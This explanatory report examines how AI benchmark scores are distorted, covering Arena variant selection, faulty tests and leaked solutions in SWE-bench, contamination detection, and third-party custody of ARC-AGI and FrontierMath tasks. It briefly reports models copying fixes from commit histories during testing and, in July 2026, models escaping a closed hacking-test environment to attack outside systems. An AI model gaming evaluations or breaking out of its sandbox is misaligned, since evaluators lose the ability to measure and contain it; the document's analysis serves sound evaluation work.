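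Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish the score of every variant and cap the number that a provider can test at once, for instance at three. Arena has not adopted either proposal, though these two would do most to limit selection. Its policy still lets developers test several variants, with no fixed limit, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. The "preliminary" label indicates that a score may change, but not how many variants the developer tested to get it.

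### The leaderboard in late 2026

The table shows the top ten models for text on 23 November 2026, from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
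| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1503 ± 5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

Only 12 points separate third place from tenth, so even a slightly inflated score can change a model's rank. A new model with a margin of ±9 has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore score about 9 points too high, enough to move a model from tenth place to fifth.

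Scores sometimes fall after a model joins the leaderboard. In IT之家's summary of 3 August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered in fifth place with 1496 points. IT之家 reported that by 7 September it was in 22nd place with 1480 points, and in late November it had 1484. Claude Fable 5 lost only 2 points between the August and September reports. A model that enters near the top has often had some luck, even if its developer tested only one variant, and scores also shift as the opponents and questions change. Qwen's drop therefore does not show that Alibaba had chosen among many variants.

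A model's rank on Arena depends heavily on the leaderboard. In one week, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh for text but first for web development and for agents, which carry out longer tasks with software tools. Its developer, Anthropic, could truthfully advertise either first place without mentioning the seventh, an example of what Langford called "choice of measure".

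## SWE-bench Verified and the leak of public test data into training

Arena gets new questions every day, but programming benchmarks usually have a fixed set of questions, and a computer grades each answer by running it. The best known, SWE-bench, takes its questions and answers from a public website that AI developers also use for training data.

### From bug report to benchmark task

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects that keep their code and discussions on the website GitHub. People can report a fault there by opening an issue, and a programmer can propose a code change to fix it by opening a pull request. The pull requests used in SWE-bench also include tests, which are small programs that check whether the changed code works.

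In each task, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the language model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It writes its own fix, called a patch, without seeing the tests. The patch must pass tests that failed on the old code, which check that the fault is gone, and tests that already passed, which check that nothing else has broken. In one task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes when it reads the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the test checks that it now returns the right expression.

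Many of the original tasks were unfair. For example, one issue reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy", but the test required a warning in the exact words the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see. To remove such tasks, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers examined each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. About 540 tasks passed, and 500 of these became SWE-bench Verified.

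OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks as it could, but only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer more than an hour, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore describes the benchmark as a test of whether AI can make simple edits to a codebase. It also points out that real issues are rarely as clearly written as the ones in the benchmark.

In August 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified tasks, about twice its score on the original benchmark. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. Some of this rise came from better scaffolds, the programs that let a model read files, run code and try again. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores in its own tests improved significantly in February 2026,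 when Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the software environments and the limits on how much text a model could process.

### Correct patches that fail

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

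The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only 6 points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentioned. A correct patch that used any other name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a SymPy pull request that fixed three issues. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The other seven had various other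 faults.

OpenAI had selected tasks that were hard for o3, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without such knowledge would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record, which might explain much of the slowdown. This ceiling is rough, because a model can sometimes guess what a faulty test requires, and the tasks OpenAI did not audit may have faults too.

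### Signs that models had seen the solutions

OpenAI first suspected a leak when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required adding to the web framework Django a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that a parameter of this name had appeared in about version 4.1. Many Django programmers know this today, but nobody could have looked it up while the issue was still open.

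OpenAI then tested what its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and 15 turns to draw out what the model under test had memorized. Other models graded the answers and checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions.

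The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model had memorised the fix. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and returned details of the issue and the exact change to the code, which it could not have worked out from the identifier. GPT-5.2 wrote the right two lines after a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing, but a good programmer might write nearly the same lines from that hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the lines below it that the fix had removed. Those lines were in the old code, which every model can read during the test. This shows that Claude had memorised part of the project, but not necessarily the fix.

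OpenAI also reported that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training. It did not publish how many tasks the models remembered, so its evidence shows that solutions had leaked but not how much the leak raised any model's score.

### How the two faults combine

Tests that reject correct patches lower scores, and leaked solutions raise them. If a task has both problems, remembering the original fix may be almost the only way to pass. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible tasks from memory, those tasks added 6.2 points to its score, slightly more than the record had risen in six months. According to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*, the top six models were within 1.3 points of one another, so small differences in what they remembered could have decided their order.

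The two faults also need different repairs. Better tests would let correct patches pass but would not stop a model from reproducing a memorised fix. New tasks would prevent that, but their tests could be just as faulty.

Tests can also be too lenient. In 2025 researchers used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench and found 345 incorrect patches that had passed the original tests. Correcting these results affected 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

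METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three projects, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. Even if no test data has leaked, then, a score of 60% does not mean a model can deal with 60% of a project's issues unaided. The AI systems might still have been capable of acceptable work, because they had no chance to revise their patches after criticism, as a human programmer would.

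Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure this directly. It grades patches by criteria that include both design and correctness, and gives no credit to a patch that fails an essential criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. As with the new ImageNet pictures, such a drop may mean that a model had overfitted the old test, or only that the new tasks are harder.

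### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that Scale AI had built in a similar way. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's public part as 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, working five to a task in a separate review, judged 249 broken.

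These counts make the record score look suspicious. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. If 249 of the 731 are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed what the tests required or known the solution.

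Some models found solutions during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from a project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. Noqta (2026) reports that a separate audit by the company Datacurve found that the benchmark graded about a third of attempts wrongly. Datacurve had an interest in this result because it published the audit alongside its own competing benchmark, but OpenAI's later audit also found widespread faults.

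### Five ways an answer can reach a model

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify leaks by the protections that stop them.

| Kind of leak | What reaches the model | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question, exact or rephrased | Keeping the questions private, or removing them from the training data |
| Derivative | The document the question came from | Checking whether the sources are public, or writing questions that combine several sources |
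| Temporal | A later event that reveals the answer | Asking about things that were unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | Many questions of the same pattern | Changing names and numbers, or generating new questions |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolating the test and reading the record of what the model did |

Keeping a test set private stops only direct leaks. SWE-bench is vulnerable to at least three of the five kinds of leak, because anyone can download its tasks, the original fixes are on GitHub, and a model may find a fix in the project's history during the test.

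Isolating the test can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their closed environment and attacked outside systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key, and that someone had altered the record in the one case investigators examined. They therefore recommend monitoring the environment's boundary separately.

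### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that the creators of a benchmark put in its files. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, introduced the idea in 2022. *BetterBench* (2024) explains that AI developers can search their training data for the code and discard any file that contains it. The code can also expose a leak after training. Nobody could guess it, so a model that reproduces it must have trained on some document that contains it.

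The method fails if someone copies the questions without the canary, or if a developer doesn't filter for it. A year after BIG-bench introduced its canary, OpenAI found that so much of the benchmark had leaked into its training data that it could not use the benchmark. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists five models that have reproduced the BIG-bench canary, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This doesn't prove that they trained on the questions, because articles about the benchmark may contain the canary too.

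According to the post, Google chooses to search for the text of benchmark questions rather than filter by canary strings. This also catches copies that lack a canary string, but Google has to know the questions, whereas a canary can mark an obscure benchmark or a discussion of one. Each method catches leaks that the other misses, so a developer has good reason to use both.

Other steps in preparing the data may undo some of this work. *Gaperon* (2025) found that some programs for selecting high-quality text increase the share of leaked test questions, perhaps because test questions resemble good teaching material.

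### Encrypted files and licences

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends putting test data in a password-protected file and publishing the password next to it. Anyone can open the file, but a program that automatically collects web pages will gather only scrambled text. Compression alone is not enough, because some of these programs unpack compressed files.

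They also recommend a "no derivatives" licence, which forbids distributing altered versions of the data, including a decrypted copy. The licence does not itself forbid training. Both measures assume that developers want clean tests and need protection only from accidents. A developer who wants to cheat can use the password, and one careless user who posts the questions in plain text can undo the protection for everyone.

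Encryption also does not protect test data when someone tests a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every question in readable form. Jacovi and colleagues advise researchers not to test such models unless the developer promises not to train on the questions.

Encrypting SWE-bench or adding a canary could not have protected it well, because the original issues and fixes would have remained on GitHub in plain text. Jacovi and colleagues advise against using any material that appears on the internet with its solution, as all of SWE-bench does. After its audit, OpenAI called for more tasks written privately by experts.

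### Questions newer than the training data

Fresh questions, which Arena and LiveBench use, can also protect programming benchmarks. LiveCodeBench records the date of each problem so that testers can choose ones written after a model's training ended. The dates can also reveal contamination. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. The newer problems might have been harder, so the best evidence would come from several models that each score lower on problems written after their own training ended.

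SWE-rebench applies the same idea to software issues. Its February 2026 edition used issues filed between 2 January and 1 March in 46 projects. AI Productivity reports that the leading models were almost 6 points apart on this edition, compared with 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified, and suggests that contamination had hidden the differences. That is possible, but the faulty tests in Verified may also have narrowed the gap by limiting how high the best models could score.

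Jacovi and colleagues point out that only models that already exist are sure not to have trained on new questions, so someone has to keep paying for more. Each new set may also differ in difficulty, which makes scores from different months hard to compare. And a model that can search the web during the test may find an answer posted since its training ended.

Some benchmarks reduce the cost by generating questions automatically. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests medical physics calculations, uses a secret key to generate its 1,200 questions. If they leak, a new key will produce a new set. A published hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, would reveal any later change to the values in the questions. A new key makes memorised answers useless, but a developer could still fit a model to the generator. New questions from the same generator would not expose this, just as new instances made of exact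 triples would not expose Falkenauer's kind of overfitting.

### Looking for contamination afterwards

Outsiders can search a model's training data only if its developer publishes it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* examined 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had published enough data to judge the overlap with test sets. For the rest, researchers have to infer contamination from how the models behave.

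One way to detect leaked test data is to give a model the beginning of a question and check whether it can supply the rest. The Decoder reports that researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 the first 60% of mathematics problems and concluded that its high scores came mainly from memorisation. Its performance fell sharply on newly created tests.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes another method of detecting contamination, which uses the order of the questions. A model that trained on a benchmark's file may have memorised the order as well as the text. A tester measures the probability that the model assigns to the questions in the published order and in 99 random orders. If the benchmark's creators put the questions in random order and the model did not train on the file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest probability.

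This is unusually strong evidence, because it does not depend on how difficult or familiar the questions are. But the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies withhold. The method will also miss a leak if the training data contained the questions separately or in a different order, so a negative result does not rule out a leak.

Researchers can check a leak-detection method by causing a leak themselves. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) did this by training GPT-3.5 on small samples from three datasets. This check can show that a method catches a known leak, but not how many leaks of other kinds it would miss.

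### Rephrased questions

Searching training data for strings of words from a test misses many rephrased or translated questions, as NVIDIA found when it cleaned its own data. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They searched 1% of the data from the first stage of training and all of the data from the later stages. A program found the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged whether learning to solve the problem in each passage would be enough to solve the test question.

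They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test based on the programming contest site CodeForces. They then tried the cleaning methods published by several AI developers. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

This definition of a match is very broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its match is another function that does the same. Any large collection of Python code will contain such a function, and learning from it is part of learning to program. Whether such a match makes the score misleading depends on whether people use the score to judge performance on common exercises or on unfamiliar problems.

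The training experiments provide better evidence of harm. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half, whether the copies were exact or rephrased. It did not rise on a related test of detective stories, so the model had apparently learned how to answer MuSR questions specifically. Comparing its scores on public and hidden MuSR questions would not reveal this, because it would do equally well on both. However, the detective stories are a weak comparison because Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on them.

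They also mixed rephrased MuSR questions into other training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how common such matches are. Accuracy on the remaining MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. But their search had found no copies of MuSR in the data they examined, so the experiment shows what a leak of that size could do, not how much Olmo 3's published score was inflated.

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open language model it had accidentally trained on rephrased questions from GPQA, a science benchmark. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium meant to use only the training portions of 25 benchmarks, rephrased in English and German. GPQA has no training portion, but the website that hosts it labels all its test questions "train", and the consortium's program selected data by that label.

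Nobody noticed the leak during training. The model's score on the hardest GPQA questions rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, but gradually, and scores on other benchmarks improved by similar amounts. Outsiders discovered it because the consortium had published its data. The consortium then removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the overall scores for every model it had compared, and reported that the ranking had not changed.

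It now checks every dataset against a list of portions that are safe to use, which would have prevented this mistake. It also searches its data for strings of words from the tests, but this could easily miss the rephrased and translated questions that caused the problem.

### Should every leaderboard have an audit trail?

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every score would come with a record of how people checked the benchmark, what they removed, what they did about leaks, and which unstated requirements the tests imposed. If part of the benchmark was cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show each model's score on that part.

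A second score that leaves out the faulty tasks could change the ranking. Suppose model A passes 405 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. Model B passes 380, none of them faulty. A leads by 81.0% to 76.0% overall, but on the other 418 tasks B leads by 90.9% to 89.5%. The second score would correct for much of the damage from faulty tests, but A might still pass some of the sound tasks because their solutions were in its training data.

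Outsiders cannot calculate this score for real models, because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task for either benchmark. If it published the verdicts, a list of the tests' unstated requirements could end up in training data, but that risk seems acceptable for benchmarks that OpenAI has already told people to stop using.

Developers already disclose some of the problem. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it mentioned evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Readers of such notes learn that memorisation may have affected the score, but not how far to discount it.

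Angulo and colleagues propose a standard form to accompany each score, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. A developer who rents a model from another company often cannot know what it was trained on, and saying so is more useful than leaving the question out. The researchers also had two people check 41 documents that report evaluations, and none addressed all five kinds of leak. The two often disagreed about how to classify what they read, so the survey's more detailed figures are less reliable.

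Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for its predecessor, but did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them. Keeping tasks private makes them less likely to leak, but prevents outsiders from finding faulty tests like those in SWE-bench.

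## ARC-AGI and FrontierMath: test data kept by a third party

When a company tests its model on its own private tasks, readers have to trust the company about both the tasks and the score. For two well-known benchmarks, an outside organisation keeps the tasks and runs the tests. ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from Epoch AI.

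### The puzzles and who may see them

Chollet, an AI researcher, devised ARC-AGI to test whether a system can solve puzzles unlike any it has seen before. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, an outlined shape might reappear filled in yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and ARC Prize accepts the answer only if every square has the right colour. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles require only basic knowledge that children typically acquire before the age of four.

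ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, has the same format as the first version but harder tasks. At least two people solved each task in two attempts or fewer. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small interactive games, according to the blogger ddxgz. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal.

| Set | Who can see the tasks | What it is for |
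|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Practice, research and unverified scores |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the companies whose servers receive the tasks during a test | Verified scores for commercial models |
| Private | A few trusted people | The prize competition |

To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks to a company's servers. It requires the company to agree not to keep them and switches off web search because a query could leak a task. It acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

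The private set is safer because competitors submit their programs to Kaggle, which runs them without internet access. A program therefore cannot send the tasks to anyone. It also cannot use a model on another company's servers, so the leading commercial models cannot be tested on the private set unless their makers hand them over.

Organisers of earlier competitions had also run entrants' programs on unseen data. Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022), in *AMLB*, describe contests in which programs had to build models for new datasets without human help. Some datasets came from public collections, so the organisers reformatted them to conceal their origin. Most programs failed to return a result on at least some datasets, for instance because they ran out of memory. A low score on hidden data can therefore be due to a technical fault that the entrant had no chance to notice.

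### Comparing public and hidden scores

A system that scores much higher on the public tasks than on the hidden ones may have overfitted the public ones. The table shows results for the first version of ARC-AGI, from ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The icecuber entry won a competition in 2020.

| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's entry | 42% | 43% |
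| icecuber | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

Icecuber's score fell by more than half, but the three commercial models' scores also fell, by between a third and almost a half. ARC Prize says the public tasks in this version are easier, which probably explains part of icecuber's drop too. The score of Greenblatt's entry did not drop, so the difference in difficulty may not affect every method equally.

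ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked or developers may have overfitted to them, but a new model may also be able to solve almost any puzzle of this kind. For example, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 2 if one model scored 80% on public tasks and 60% on semi-private ones, and its successor scored 99% and 97%.

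When ARC Prize verifies an outside entry, it accepts the score only if the public and semi-private results are close. The permitted difference is 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3, whose public games are harder than the hidden ones. The 3-point limit is strict for small sets of tasks. If each set were a random sample of 100 tasks, the two scores of a system with a true accuracy of 50% would differ by more than 3 points about 60% of the time.

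For its main leaderboard, ARC Prize tests commercial services only if they earn more than $10 million a month. It reasons that companies with so many customers are under pressure to build models that work well in general. This pressure applies to the models customers use, but not necessarily to the ones companies submit for testing. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 88% with far more computing power. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), one of the versions OpenAI later released scored 53%.

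### ARC-AGI in late 2026

The best commercial model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that passes information between the game and the model.

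ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long conversations. The run with the higher score used a lower reasoning setting and cost less, $19,000 compared with $26,000.

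OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With OpenAI's own harness, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. This does not look like overfitting, since the added features help with any long task. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while OpenAI's shows more of what its customers could achieve.

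Publishing the test harness helps settle such questions, which hiding the games does not do. ARC Prize publishes its harness and replays of the games, so OpenAI could run its model with both setups and show what made the difference.

The ARC Prize Foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness.

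Chen's result is strong evidence of progress on this kind of puzzle, because the program ran offline on hidden tasks. It could still be a case of Falkenauer's method overfitting if people take the score as a measure of general reasoning. Competitors had years to adapt their methods to coloured grids, and testing on new grids of the same kind would not reveal whether the methods depend on that adaptation. But the winning programs are open source, so other researchers can adapt them to different puzzles and see how well they work.

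### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original problems written by mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve. A program checks the answer, which is often a whole number or a formula. Because the problems were unpublished, many people assumed that no AI company could see them.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Epoch AI had told them to keep their problems confidential, and they had signed agreements to do so.

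Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would receive those problems without their solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

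In reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. He said that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. He also described the holdout as if it already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that it was still in development. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout.

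Some readers wanted the promise in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that a written promise would help, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it, and companies often do not notice what they are training on. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. OpenAI could test many small or half-trained models on the problems and use the scores to guide its design decisions. This would be adaptive reuse with no limit on submissions, since OpenAI had the answers. The post's author had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, but nobody published evidence of how often it did so or how much it gained.

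### What the holdout showed

The o3 version that OpenAI released scored about 10% on FrontierMath in independent tests, according to posts collected by Lightnews. There are more ordinary explanations for the drop from 25% than OpenAI having trained the earlier version on the answers. In a comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI notes that the o3 announcement contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, and suggests that the higher score may have come from much more computing power, extra tools or a vote among many answers. The preview of o3 also did better than the released version on ARC-AGI-1, where OpenAI did not have the semi-private answers.

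A more direct check is to compare a model's scores on the problems OpenAI can see with its scores on the holdout. FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives both scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2026. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48, and neither for the other 20.

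| Problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. This is reassuring, but the holdout is too small to rule out a substantial effect. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true gap could be from about −5 to 25 points. In Tier 4, a random division of the problems would produce a difference of at least 30 points about 7% of the time.

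The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty. Epoch AI could check this, as with GSM1k, by publishing the same comparison for models from other companies, which have access to neither group. If the holdout problems are harder, those models will do worse on them too.

A holdout also cannot keep a model from finding relevant work that is already public. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI allows models to search for papers, but the problem was easier than its author had thought.

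### Who counts as independent?

Whiteson and colleagues thought that a secret test needs a neutral third party whom all the designers trust. Epoch AI is partly independent of OpenAI. It runs its own tests, publishes the results without needing OpenAI's approval, and has received funding for this work from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But OpenAI, whose models Epoch AI tests, paid for the problems, owns them and can see most of the answers.

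ARC Prize also accepts money from AI companies, but does not give them access to the hidden tasks. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review the testing policy, but not each result. Access matters more than funding here, because a company with the answers can overfit the benchmark even if the evaluator is honest and does not favour its donors.

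Exclusive access is a particular problem for comparisons between companies, because a customer who wants to know whether OpenAI's model is better at mathematics than Anthropic's needs a test on which neither company had an advantage. Despite its advantage, OpenAI did not stay in first place. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

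### Errors that outsiders could not find

Those scores are for a corrected version of FrontierMath. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. The following May, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The final figure was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

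Scores rose for all models after the corrections, but the rankings stayed similar. The old version was a reasonable guide to which models were better, but its errors made AI look further from expert mathematics than it was. Overfitting did not cause this underestimate.

Only 12 of the problems are public, so few outsiders could have found the errors. Publishing a benchmark does not guarantee that anyone will check it. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public for a year and a half before OpenAI reported how many of the tests were faulty, though outsiders could examine any task they doubted during that time.

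Wrong answers in a secret answer key could help detect whether a model was trained on it. If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer as the key, it may have memorised the key. The evidence is stronger if the answer is a large number that nobody would reach by an obvious mistake. Epoch AI has the old and corrected answers and could look for such matches in the records of earlier tests.

Gijsbers and colleagues argue for the opposite approach, an open benchmark with public data and published software so that anyone can repeat the tests. They want evaluators to set up each system together with its developers, because evaluators make mistakes too. In one earlier comparison, the evaluators set a program to optimise a different measure from the one they scored it on. Such mistakes are easier to find in an open benchmark, but contamination is also easier.

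Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many disciplines, combines the two approaches. Its makers published most of the questions and kept some private to check for overfitting.

A test can also be both open and protected if it asks questions that nobody has answered yet. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The whole test can be public because there is no answer key to leak. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems with a budget of $300 for each, and the other four systems solved none.

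This works only once for each problem, since later models can train on a published proof. Failures are also harder to interpret, because a system may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean, and some of the conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove in Lean. Four of the five systems scored zero, so the benchmark cannot yet rank them.

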